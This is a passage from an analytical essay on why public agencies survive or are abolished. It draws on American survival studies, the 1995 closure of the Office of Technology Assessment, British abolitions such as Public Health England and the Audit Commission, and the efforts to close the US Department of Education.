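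The researchers allowed the effect of each design feature to change as an agency aged. For a board or commission, their estimates give this hazard ratio at age t:

e^(3.45 − 1.85 × ln t)

At two years old, an agency with a board had almost nine times the risk of an agency without one. The ratio fell to 1 at about six and a half years and to 0.12 by age twenty. Independence, meaning that an agency was not part of a larger organisation, roughly tripled the risk at age two, made no difference at about five and a half, and cut it by almost four-fifths at twenty.

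Insulation was probably harmful at first because the early closures had little to do with hostile successors. About half of the organisations were gone within 12 years, before Republicans had won either the presidency or Congress. Of all those that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress. Democrats were reorganising their own emergency programs, and a design meant to protect agencies from opponents would not have helped. The later years are a better test of insulation, and the results for those years mostly agree with Lewis's. Ronald Reagan, who promised to shrink the bureaucracy, abolished no New Deal organisations.

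These estimates come from 47 agency deaths, though, and they are not all consistent. Being outside the president's office and the cabinet departments reportedly lowered an agency's risk of dying until about year 14 and raised it afterwards, which is the opposite pattern. The main published estimates show no such reversal. Having a statute made no clear difference. The hazard ratio was 1.4, with a range from 0.5 to about 4, so the data can't rule out the halving that Lewis found.

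An official expiry date made no clear difference either. Boin and colleagues speculate that opponents may not bother to attack an agency that is due to close anyway, and that its staff have a strong reason to prove its worth before then. They conclude that no combination of design features guarantees survival, and that founders should leave an agency room to adapt.

### Adapting, and competing with other agencies

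Boin and Kuipers later tested this advice themselves in the study of 142 independent agencies. Many scholars of public administration believe that organisations must keep adapting to survive. Researchers who study populations of businesses often believe the opposite, arguing that change is expensive, usually comes too late and makes an organisation look unreliable.

Boin and colleagues found that adding goals to a mission statement, removing them, or leaving the statement unchanged had no clear effect on agency survival overall. Some agencies never changed their statements, while 13 changed theirs at least 20 times.

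Only the timing of a mission change mattered. Agencies that changed their missions shortly before Congress or the president intervened had four times the usual risk, and those that changed in the same year had an even higher risk. Those that changed within two years afterwards had about an eighth of the usual risk, although that estimate is very imprecise. The researchers recommend that agencies wait for clear orders. This fits Lewis's theory, since an agency that follows a new law is moving towards what Congress wants. But the lower risk may reflect the law itself rather than the agency's response to it, because legislators who have just revised an agency's mandate have chosen to keep the agency.

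Even a well-designed agency may be at greater risk when there are many other agencies. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that the risk of termination fell as the number of agencies grew to 66, then rose. Above 66, a further 10% increase in the number of agencies raised each one's risk by about 19%. There have been at least 66 agencies every year since 1973.

The danger was greatest for agencies whose founding president had left office, even if the successor came from the same party. The researchers estimate that an increase from 70 agencies to 75 made such an agency's risk 23 times as high, which is hard to believe. In their simpler model, which does not separate founding presidents from later ones, the risk rises by roughly a third. The number of agencies is also the same for every agency in a given year, so the analysis cannot easily separate the effect of crowding from that of anything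 else that changed over the decades.

The study also provides a rough test of financial independence, because some of the agencies were public corporations with their own revenue. Their risk was 0.58 times that of the others, with a range of about 0.2 to 1.5. Such a wide range suggests there were too few cases to tell whether revenue matters, although the researchers conclude that it does not appear to.

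### The democratic objection

The "adverse consequence" in the title of Lewis's article is that insulation constrains whoever wins the next election, including a president elected to bring change. Agencies without insulation die sooner, so insulated ones accumulate, and each new president takes over a government slightly harder to direct than the last, though nobody chose this. Lewis argues that presidents, who are the only officials besides vice presidents elected by the whole country, become less able to respond to the voters who elected them.

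As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways, saying "Transportation should be no political football." As president, he found transport policy incoherent and spread across agencies he could not control, and he came to support putting them into a single department.

Boin and colleagues also worry that if politicians could make an agency permanent, it would have less reason to serve the public well, because later governments could no longer threaten to close it. They take some comfort from their results, which suggest that nobody can design an agency to be permanent.

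Defenders of insulation can reply that Congress is elected too, and that the separation of powers exists partly to stop policy from changing completely every four years. Lewis accepts that stability is one of its aims, but he thinks stability has a drawback, because policy stays close to the views of moderate legislators no matter how people vote for president.

The objection applies much more to fixed terms than to statutes. Elected politicians can still close an agency created by statute, but more of them have to agree. Fixed terms can leave a defeated president's appointees in charge for years. Of the five protections Lewis tested, fixed terms also have the weakest evidence that they help agencies survive.

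## The 1995 Congress: the Office of Technology Assessment and three science bureaus

Most of the protections Lewis tested limit what a president can do, so they are less useful against a hostile Congress. In November 1994, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. Over the next two years, the new majority closed or merged several expert agencies, including Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small body that had advised legislators on science and technology since the early 1970s.

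### A small office, carefully designed

Congress created OTA by statute in October 1972. Members had complained that when the executive branch proposed a new technology, the experts who testified about it usually came from the executive branch too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) estimates that OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. These generally gave Congress options rather than recommendations.

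The founders designed the office to keep either party from controlling it. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed a director for up to six years. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start an assessment, so ordinary members had to go through one of them.

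OTA was tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the legislative branch's $2.4 billion cost. *On the Edge* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, gives OTA's last full budget as $21.97 million and its staff as 190.

On paper, OTA had three of the five protections that Lewis later linked to longer agency lives: a statute, party balance among its leaders, and a budget request that the president did not control.

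### The complaints

Critics' main complaints, which predated the Republican majority, were that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, took too long and leaned to the left.

As early as 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, passed on colleagues' complaints about duplication, according to the Congressional Research Service. An OTA assessment could take 18 months or more, and Congress might vote before it was finished. OTA's defenders replied that it gave briefings, testified and published shorter papers while an assessment was under way, and that no other agency offered the same technical depth.

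The charge of bias had some basis in OTA's early years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working in the office. The board then stepped back from hiring, and a new director, John Gibbons, kept the office out of partisan fights.

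OTA faced the charge again in 1984, when it published a sceptical paper on President Reagan's planned missile defence system and refused a Pentagon request to withdraw it. In one paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the system but praised the office's quality controls.

By 1995, the people closing OTA rarely criticised its work in public. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the House bill, said it had "done a good job" with "good, solid professionals". Senator Connie Mack, his Senate counterpart, also spoke well of its work at a May hearing, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Mack objected that others did some of the same research and that some of the topics were not really about technology.

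### How Congress withdrew the money

Packard's subcommittee voted on June 8 to leave OTA out of the bill funding Congress for the coming year. OTA's opponents could therefore close the agency without repealing its statute, as long as they stopped its supporters from putting the money back.

Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a compromise that would cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move the agency into the Library of Congress. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House voted 228 to 201 to adopt Houghton's version of a rescue amendment, then rejected the amendment by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the amendment passed by 220 to 204, with about thirty Republicans in favour.

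Packard had told the House just before the vote that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment. He also complained that the money would come out of the Library's budget and force it to cut cataloguing and preservation, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). The Congressional Research Service's history reports that the transfer amendment failed, but the roll call in the Record shows that it passed.

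The Senate, however, voted 54 to 45 on July 20 against a similar $15 million rescue, whose sponsors included the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens (AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995)). A week later, negotiators from the two houses agreed on a final bill without OTA. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, called the office "a luxury", and the negotiators accepted this view, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from an association of social science societies. Each house could then only accept or reject the whole bill, which also funded the rest of Congress.

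OTA therefore closed even though a majority of the House had voted to keep it. It also had 45 supporters in the Senate, more than the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster against a repeal bill. They could in theory have held up the spending bill, but that would have delayed Congress's own budget to save an office that cost less than 1% of it. A presidential veto was also unlikely. AIP predicted in July that President Clinton would not confront Congress over how it ran its own business.

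The office shut on September 29, 1995, the last working day of the fiscal year. The spending law that formally provided for its closure, Public Law 104-53, followed on November 19. The law gave OTA $3.6 million for an "orderly closure", let it use $2.5 million from the previous year, and capped the remaining staff at 17. The office's records and computers went to the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings.

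Carpenter and Lewis argue that high closing costs protect agencies. Closing OTA cost only about $6 million, little more than a quarter of its annual budget.

### The statute is still there

The 1995 law refers to "the abolition" of OTA, but it did not repeal the 1972 act, which is still in force. PolicyRisk's *Office of Technology Assessment*, a copy of the federal code updated in September 2026, still contains the sentence that creates the office and the provisions on its duties and board. Congress could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a new board, without passing another authorization.

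OTA is better described as terminated than as an extreme case of hollowing out, because the organisation itself ended. Congress provided money specifically to close it, and it has had no director, board or employees for three decades.

The standard measure of hostility also fits this case badly. The threat to OTA came from Republicans in Congress, but the survival studies would class Clinton as the unfriendly president because OTA began under Richard Nixon, a Republican. The studies would also count 1995 as a year of divided government, which on average lowers the risk of termination.

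### Three science bureaus

The same Congress decided the fate of three science bureaus in the Interior Department, all of which faced proposals for abolition.

The Bureau of Mines began in 1910, after a series of deadly mine explosions. It had lost its power to inspect mines in 1973, and by 1995 it mainly did research and collected statistics on minerals. As with OTA, Congress provided money only for its closure, and it shut in early 1996. About 1,000 people lost their jobs. Research on miners' health and safety survived and eventually moved to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, while the mineral statistics went to the Geological Survey.

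The National Biological Service was only two years old. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt had created it by order in 1993, bringing together biologists from the department's other bureaus. A bill to establish it in law passed the House but not the Senate. Landowners feared that its surveys would find endangered species on their property and lead to restrictions. Congress stopped funding it as a separate agency, and in 1996 its research became a division of the Geological Survey.

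The Geological Survey, founded in 1879, survived. It cut several hundred geology jobs in 1995, but it kept its own work and gained the biologists and the mineral statistics.

The table compares these bureaus with OTA and with the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost. Budgets are approximate.

| Body | Age in 1995 | Created by | Yearly budget | Main users | Outcome |
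|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 23 | Statute | $22 million | Congressional committees | Closed |
| CBO | 21 | Statute | $24 million | All of Congress, for every budget | Kept |
| Bureau of Mines | 85 | Statute | $150 million | Mining companies, safety specialists | Closed, some work moved |
| National Biological Service | 2 | Secretary's order | $160 million | Other Interior bureaus | Absorbed |
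| Geological Survey | 116 | Statute | $570 million | States, cities, engineers, emergency planners | Kept |

Age does not explain which bodies closed, since the Bureau of Mines was 85 years old when it closed. Having a statute doesn't explain it either, because four of the five bodies had one and two of those four closed. The lack of a statute probably made the National Biological Service easier to absorb, because Congress had never approved its creation.

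Size fits the outcomes better, since the largest body survived and the smallest closed. This matches Boin and colleagues' finding that agencies with small budgets are at higher risk. But the CBO, which survived, was almost exactly as small as OTA, served the same Congress and was only two years younger.

The two offices differed much more in how badly Congress needed them. Immediately after the vote to save OTA, the House debated giving the CBO another $1.1 million. Congress had just passed a law to discourage itself from imposing costs on states and cities without paying for them. Republicans wanted the law, and it could not work without the CBO's estimates. Nothing comparable depended on OTA, and a committee could pass a bill on fusion energy or gene therapy without consulting it.

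State and local governments rely on the Geological Survey's stream gauges for flood warnings and water planning, and they help pay for many of the gauges. Engineers and emergency planners use its maps and earthquake data. Closing the Survey would have created problems in every state.

### No defenders, or a useful symbol?

These comparisons support the view that good technical work does not protect an agency unless some group will fight for the agency. In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) concluded that Congress chose to close OTA because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency. Congressional Quarterly had made the same point before the closure, calling OTA "an easy kill".

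OTA had supporters, as the House vote showed, but most of them would lose little if it closed. The Federation of American Scientists argues that too few members used the office. OTA's rules contributed to this by requiring requests to go through committee chairs and the board. After the 1994 election, every committee had a new Republican chair, so many of the people who had requested OTA's reports could no longer do so. Voters were unlikely to punish a member for closing it.

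The Bureau of Mines is a harder case for this view because it closed despite having an obvious clientele in the mining industry. Perhaps the companies did not value its research enough to fight for it, but if we infer this from the closure itself, the theory can explain any outcome. The survival of the bureau's safety research is better evidence for the view, since miners and their unions had a clear stake in it.

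A rival explanation is that the new leaders wanted a visible cut to Congress's own budget. The Republicans' election manifesto, the Contract with America, had promised one, along with a one-third cut in committee staff. Packard presented the bill as proof to the public that Congress could downsize, and closing a whole agency shows this more clearly than trimming several. In the first year, the closure saved only about $11 million more in new money than Houghton's $15 million compromise would have, or half a percent of a $2.2 billion bill.

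This explains why Republicans looked within the legislative branch for an agency to close. It doesn't explain why they picked OTA rather than the CBO, or why the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's much larger auditor, faced a 25% cut instead of closure. It also doesn't explain what happened to the Interior bureaus, which were not part of Congress's budget. Bimber combines the two explanations, arguing that powerful constituencies kept Congress from making serious cuts to the bureaucracy, so it made a symbolic one where nobody powerful would object.

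Old resentment over missile defence may also have played a part. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, cited by the Congressional Research Service, said Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it was biased. But several prominent conservatives, including Hatch and Representative Henry Hyde, tried to save it, so ideology alone is unlikely to explain its closure.

### What took over, and the attempts at revival

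The House Appropriations Committee said in 1995 that other agencies could take over any of OTA's work that Congress still needed. For several years, no agency fully did so. In 2002 the GAO published a trial assessment on using fingerprints and other biometric data for border security. By April 2020 it had completed 16 assessments. OTA had produced 51 reports in 1994 alone, though not all of them were full assessments.

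In 2019, at Congress's direction, the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, with plans to grow from 49 people to as many as 140. That is close to OTA's old limit of 143 permanent staff, though the GAO team also audits federal science programs. Congress gave the GAO this role through instructions attached to spending bills. As of 2020, OTA's statute was still in force although the office had no staff, and no statute specifically authorised the GAO's technology assessments.

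Attempts to bring OTA back have repeatedly failed. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against an amendment by Representative Rush Holt to rebuild some of OTA's capacity, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In 2019 the House approved $6 million to reopen the office, but the final law left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration studied Congress's need for scientific advice that year but did not evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had already chosen the GAO, a partial replacement, for the job.

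The latest attempt to revive OTA began on October 29, 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office, presents the new office as an update of OTA for an age of artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology. The Federation of American Scientists supports a revival but warns that a new office will last only if many more members use it from the start.

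## British agencies and the ministers who abolish them

British ministers usually have a majority in Parliament, so they face fewer obstacles than opponents of American agencies do, and they often close public bodies. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023), a report for the Institute for Government think tank, found that two-thirds of the public bodies that existed in 2010 had gone by 2023, although some had only changed category.

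### What a minister can close alone

Executive agencies are the easiest bodies to close. Each belongs to a government department but has its own chief executive and performance targets, and provides a service such as running job centres. Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?* traces them to a report called Next Steps, which Margaret Thatcher received in early 1987 but held back until after that year's election. By the early 2000s, more than three-quarters of civil servants worked in executive agencies or similarly run bodies. An executive agency usually has no legal existence apart from its department, so a minister can merge it back into the department by administrative decision. The same is true of a unit inside a department, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

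Public Health England was an executive agency that dealt with both infectious diseases and long-term problems such as obesity. In June 2020 Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the prime minister, complained in a leaked email that people had told him "total rubbish" about needing a bill to abolish it. Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced its closure two months later, but splitting up its work took until October 2021. One person involved told Dalton and colleagues that the abolition took about 20% of senior managers' working hours during some of the worst months of the pandemic.

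Non-departmental public bodies stand further from ministers, and many are set up by statute. In Britain, a statute protects a body mainly because changing the law to abolish it takes up the government's time. The Hearing Aid Council, which regulated people who sell hearing aids, had a budget of only £1.3 million, and its leaders wanted to close it. They still needed an act of Parliament, and the council was too small to justify its own bill. Its staff eventually got two sections added to a large health bill already going through Parliament.

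The table, based on the cases in Dalton and colleagues' report, shows how long five abolitions took.

| Body | Own statute | Created under | Decision to end it under | Announcement to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Border Agency (final part) | No | Labour | Conservative-led coalition | Under a month |
| Public Health England | No | Conservative-led coalition | Conservatives | About 14 months |
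| General Teaching Council for England | Yes | Labour | Conservative-led coalition | About 22 months |
| Audit Commission | Yes | Conservatives | Conservative-led coalition | About 4½ years |
| Hearing Aid Council | Yes | Labour | Labour | About 5 years |

The three bodies with statutes took the longest to close, but they all closed. Three of the five ended under the party that had created them. Dalton and colleagues chose these cases for their interesting lessons, so they may not be typical. They do show that an agency can't count on its founding party to protect it.

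### A new minister can be enough

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on ministers. It applies survival models, the kind of statistics Lewis used for American agencies, to British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. The data come from a University of Exeter project that recorded each agency's lifespan, budget, staffing, funding sources, media coverage and performance.

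The study tested whether agencies were more likely to be terminated after a change of government, prime minister or departmental minister, and whether they were at greater risk when the politicians overseeing them were not the ones who had established them. It found that ministers tend to terminate agencies created by previous ministers, especially agencies that get a lot of media attention. It attributes this to ministers wanting to make their mark.

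This danger differs from the one in the American theories, where an agency's enemies want to change its policies. A minister who wants to make a mark may not object to an agency's policies, and may belong to the same party as the minister who set it up. Bipartisan support at its founding would not protect the agency much, because the new minister objects to it for being someone else's idea.

New ministers also arrive much more often than new governments. Power changed parties twice between 1989 and 2012, in 1997 and 2010. *Why sacking incompetent ministers like Gavin Williamson isn’t always a good idea* (Scott, 2020) reports that cabinet ministers who left their posts in the 2010s had held them for an average of 757 days. At that rate, an agency that lasts ten years will answer to about five ministers. All but one of the new prime ministers since 1950 had also rearranged government departments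 in some way, according to the Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010).

Good performance did not seem to protect agencies. James and colleagues concluded that politics mattered more. They found that an agency's performance against official targets was unrelated to its risk of termination, and that replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced.

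That may be a little too strong, because targets mostly measure routine work, and ministers may care more about failures that newspapers report. Theresa May, then home secretary, broke up the UK Border Agency after its staff relaxed identity checks to shorten queues, in some cases without her knowledge. Hancock closed Public Health England after criticism of its response to the pandemic. Media attention may therefore partly reflect real failures that the targets missed.

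In both cases, people involved told Dalton and colleagues that a key motive was ministers' loss of trust in the chief executive. Ministers could have changed the leadership of either agency without the expense of closing it. But they don't seem to replace agency heads routinely when power changes hands. *What explains agency heads' length of tenure?* (Petrovsky, James and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that a change of party control pushed them out.

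James and colleagues found that executive agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection from termination. One likely reason is that closing a self-funded agency saves the department little.

But fees can also create enemies. Teachers had to pay for the General Teaching Council, which kept the register of teachers and regulated the profession, and many resented paying. Education Secretary Michael Gove gave the fee's unpopularity as one reason for abolishing the council in 2010. The council's 64 members represented teachers, unions and related organisations, but seats on a body do not protect it if the people it serves don't want it.

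### When a government needs to be believed

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied a different set of British bodies, those meant to be independent of ministers. They followed 723 of them from 1985 to 2008 and left out executive agencies, which mainly deliver services.

In their theory, governments with strong majorities find it hard to make believable promises because they can change any law. A company deciding whether to build a power station wants to know that the rules won't change once it has spent the money. A government can reassure the company by handing the decisions to an independent regulator. Abolishing the regulator would make the government's other promises less believable, so the theory predicts that governments will hesitate to abolish such bodies even when they have the votes.

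Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies by their main purpose: regulating, making decisions that people could trust to be fair, providing expertise, or representing groups such as consumers. The table gives their main results. The ranges are based on their published coefficients, because the article's own ranges for the hazard ratios are miscalculated.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
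| Regulation, compared with representation | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Fair decisions, compared with representation | 0.73 | 0.52 to 1.04 |
| Expertise, compared with representation | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with an advisory body | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Government further from the founding government's views | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Government further to the right, at average public debt | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |

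("Further" in the last two rows means by one standard deviation.)

Regulators had half the yearly risk of bodies that represented the public. Since the ratios multiply, a regulator with executive powers had just over a quarter of the risk of an advisory body that represented consumers. Expert bodies seem to have had some protection too, but the evidence is weaker. The ranges for regulation and expertise overlap, so the study can't show that regulation protects a body more than expertise does. The categories were also hard to apply. The two researchers first classified the bodies separately, agreed on only 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

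Greasley and Hanretty had expected an agency's risk of abolition to rise sharply with the policy distance between the current government and the one that founded it. They measured each government's position on a left–right scale from its budget speeches, and found that distance made no difference. In Lewis's American data, a gap of two standard deviations raised the risk by 46%. The top of the British range implies an increase of only about 26% for a gap of that size.

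They suggest three explanations:

- British governments may not design agencies to favour their own side in the first place.
- Each party may hold back because it expects the other to retaliate when it returns to power.
- Agencies may adjust to a new government's wishes enough to make abolition unnecessary.

The third explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agency that survives by giving way loses some of the independence it was created for.

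Even so, the overall termination rate was high, at about 7.4% a year (420 terminations over 5,713 agency-years), compared with a little under 4% in Lewis's data. Much of the gap probably arises because Greasley and Hanretty included advisory committees, which Lewis left out, and counted mergers, splits and privatisations as terminations.

Privatisation also makes their data a poor test of financial independence. According to the published coefficients, public corporations, which get most of their income from fees, had about seven times the risk of advisory bodies in their first year, but only a little over half the risk by year nine. Many of the early "deaths" were sales of companies that the government had set up in order to sell.

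Debt had a less clear effect than the article suggests when it concludes that heavily indebted governments terminate more agencies. Its coefficients imply that, under a government of average views, a standard deviation more debt raises a five-year-old agency's risk of termination by only about 6% and lowers a ten-year-old agency's risk by about a fifth. The second figure is closer to Carpenter and Lewis's argument that governments short of money put off closures.

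The two British studies measured different things, so their findings about politics may not conflict. Greasley and Hanretty's model uses a left–right scale, which may not change when one Conservative minister replaces another, so it would miss the danger that James and colleagues found in a new minister. The studies also covered different kinds of bodies. Closing an executive agency that processes paperwork breaks no promise to investors or the public, so a minister can do it with little damage to the government's reputation. Neither study shows whether a new minister also endangers independent bodies.

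The Food Standards Agency shows that credibility can save an agency from abolition without protecting all its functions. A Labour government set it up in 2000, after a decade of food scares had destroyed much of the public's trust in ministers' assurances. The coalition elected in 2010 reportedly considered abolishing it, then kept it but moved its work on food labelling and authenticity to departments run by ministers. After horse meat turned up in beef ready meals, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

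### The review of 2010

In October 2010 the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats published plans for 901 public bodies, a programme newspapers called the "bonfire of the quangos". "Quango" is a common and usually unfriendly name for a public body that ministers do not directly control. The government said a body would survive if it did precise technical work, had to distribute public money impartially, or had to establish facts free of political interference.

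A parliamentary committee found that departments had applied the tests inconsistently and in some cases perhaps not at all. In *Agency termination in the UK*, O'Leary (2015) therefore looked for other factors that could explain which bodies the government kept.

The strongest predictor of survival by far was whether a body was advisory. O'Leary reports that advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive the review than others, though his method compares odds, so the difference in the chance of survival would be smaller. These bodies were typically panels of experts giving ministers technical advice, even though technical work was supposed to be a reason for keeping a body. They rarely had their own budgets, so closing them was an easy way to reduce the number of quangos but can't have saved much money.

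Age also helped predict a body's fate, but the party that had created it did not. That fits Greasley and Hanretty's result, but the test is weak because Labour had governed for the previous 13 years. Most of the bodies it had created were therefore young, which makes the effects of age and party hard to separate. Another limitation is that O'Leary studied what the government proposed, which sometimes differed from what it eventually did.

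By the headline figures, the plans would end 192 bodies and merge another 118 into 57, but 101 of those 118 were local committees that advised on appointing magistrates.

The Public Bodies Act 2011 gave the coalition the single law it wanted for changing many statutory bodies at once. The act passed after long delays and many amendments, so Parliament could still resist ministers. The Liberal Democrats had shown little interest in cutting quangos before the election, but sharing power with them did not prevent the programme, so a coalition partner protects an agency only if it cares enough to object.

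### The Audit Commission

Thatcher's Conservative government created the Audit Commission with a 1982 act. It appointed and regulated the auditors of local councils and health bodies in England, did research, and looked for fraud. Later it also inspected how well councils were run, which made it unpopular with Conservatives in opposition.

They took office in May 2010 and quickly ended the inspections. In August, Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for local government, unexpectedly announced that he would abolish the commission itself. He said it "had lost its way" and had "become a creature of the Whitehall state". His department estimated that abolishing it would save £50 million a year.

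Ministers had not worked out what would replace the Audit Commission. Marcine Waterman, its former controller of audit, told Dalton and colleagues that ministers "didn't understand enough" about the commission when they decided to abolish it. One person involved said the government did not seem to realise it would need a new law, though others disagreed. Several laws governed public audit, and the bill to abolish the commission did not reach Parliament until three years after the announcement. It became law in 2014, and the commission closed on March 31, 2015.

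The statute delayed the commission's formal end by several years, but it did not stop ministers from abolishing or privatising most of its work by 2014. According to senior figures at the commission, an official assessment suggested that closing what remained would cost more in the long run than keeping it, but the government went ahead anyway to "finish the job".

The commission's work went to several successors:

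- Private firms took over its audits.
- The National Audit Office took over the audit code and studies of value for money.
- A new company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chose auditors for councils.
- The Financial Reporting Council regulated local audits.
- A professional body for accountants registered the auditors and oversaw quality.

The National Audit Office was a sensible home for the research, but the researchers lost much of the evidence they used to get from the commission's own auditors. Audit fees later rose significantly, and councils had trouble finding enough auditors. It's hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. By 2023 the government had committed to recreating some of the commission's old functions, including collecting and analysing data on councils.

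The Conservatives who ended the commission were not the ones who had created it 28 years earlier, and it had taken on new work since then. By the usual measure, the government that ended it still counts as friendly, because Conservatives led both governments.

### NHS England

In March 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that his Labour government would abolish a much larger body, NHS England, which ran the health service in England from day to day. The Conservative-led coalition had established it through the Health and Social Care Act 2012, partly to keep ministers out of daily management. Starmer's government wanted to bring that management back into the health department.

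The government planned to complete the merger in about two years and to cut the two organisations' combined staff by about half. At the end of 2025 NHS England still existed in law, because Parliament had not yet repealed the provisions that established it. Labour had a large majority, so the main uncertainty was when the repeal would pass. Both the party and the minister had changed since 2012, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more. NHS England had taken over Public Health England's work on screening in 2021, and that work was now due to move for the second time in a few years.

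## The US Department of Education: how beneficiaries protect an agency

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, few people lost anything they would have noticed. The US Department of Education, by contrast, provides grants and loans to schools and students in every state. Politicians have been trying to abolish it almost since it opened in 1980, and it still exists, though it lost almost half its staff in 2025. Its history is a good test of whether organised beneficiaries protect an agency, which the statistical studies could not measure.

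### How policies create defenders

Herbert Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson argued in *Public Administration* (1950) that an agency needs continuing support from outside groups because legislators, who control its money and powers, pay attention to those groups. Downs similarly argued in 1967 that a bureau lasts only as long as it can show that its work is worth something to people with enough influence to keep it funded. An agency therefore draws much of its power from the groups it serves.

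Paul Pierson explained in a 1993 article and in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) how policies can create these groups, a process political scientists call policy feedback. A public pension gives older people an income, and so a reason to vote and organise to keep it. People also plan their lives around the pension, for example by saving less, so they would suffer more if a later government took it away.

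Pierson also stressed that cutting a program is politically harder than creating one, because a few people lose a lot while everyone else gains very little. Suppose Congress cuts $1 billion from grants to 10,000 school districts. The average district loses $100,000, which might mean laying off a teacher, while 150 million taxpayers save less than $7 each.

This kind of feedback works best when beneficiaries notice the benefit, know where it comes from, and each gain enough to make it worth fighting for. They also need an organisation, such as a union or an association of colleges, that can respond quickly to a threat.

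These conditions are often not met. *Reforms at Risk* (Eric Patashnik, 2008) follows major American reforms after they became law. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. But Congress gradually undid much of the 1986 tax reform, which had removed special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates and left few groups with a strong reason to defend it. Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer argued in 2013 that poor design, weak institutional support and bad timing can all prevent a policy from building support.

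Feedback can also turn people against a policy. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills, and charged older people extra to pay for it. Many of them were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

People who benefit from the Department of Education often don't recognise its role. In a 2008 survey analysed by Suzanne Mettler, more than half of people with student loans said they had never used a government social program. Even people who know that a grant comes from the government may not care which department sends it.

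### Forty years of failed attempts

Most of the department's main programs, and the groups that defend them, are older than the department. Title I grants, which help schools with many poor pupils, began in 1965. Pell Grants for low-income college students began in 1972, and the main special education law dates from 1975. The 1979 act that created the department brought together programs like these from other parts of the government.

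Supporters of federal education spending disagreed about whether education needed its own department. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, campaigned for one, but the rival American Federation of Teachers opposed it. The House approved the final bill by only 215 votes to 201.

Ronald Reagan promised to abolish the department during the 1980 campaign. In 1982 he asked Congress to replace it with a smaller foundation that would keep many of its grants and loans. The plan would have required a big political fight to achieve modest savings, and Democrats controlled the House. It had little support in either party, and Reagan eventually dropped it.

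In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House passed a budget plan that assumed that the Education, Commerce and Energy departments would be abolished. President Clinton could veto any law abolishing them, and he made protecting education spending a main theme of his 1996 campaign. By 2001 Republicans had changed course, and President George W. Bush worked with both parties to pass the No Child Left Behind Act, which gave the Education Department a much larger role in schools.

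In 2018 Donald Trump's first administration proposed merging the department with the Department of Labor. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress but did not act on the plan. In 2023 the House voted on a symbolic amendment calling for an end to the department's authority over school programs. It failed 161 to 265, and 60 Republicans voted against it.

The department has survived partly because it was created by statute, and its opponents never had the 60 Senate votes usually needed to repeal that statute. But in 2023 they failed to win even a simple majority in a Republican-controlled House. This suggests many Republicans saw a political risk in closing the department, as the clientele theory predicts. By Lewis's measures, the department should have been in serious danger, because it began under a Democratic president and Congress and is now in its third extended period under a Republican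 president and Congress.

### The staff cuts and the Supreme Court

In March 2025 the second Trump administration began to close the department without a new law. On March 11, Education Secretary Linda McMahon announced cuts that would reduce the staff from 4,133 to 2,183. About 600 of the departing employees had accepted buyouts. She called the cuts "the first step on the road to a total shutdown". Nine days later, Trump ordered her to take all lawful steps to facilitate the department's closure.

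The cuts removed nearly everyone in the office for English learners and closed seven of the civil rights office's twelve regional branches. Some units had to list the tasks the law required of them, but the lists were due two days after the layoffs. At a Senate hearing, McMahon said the department had not analysed how the cuts would affect its legal duties.

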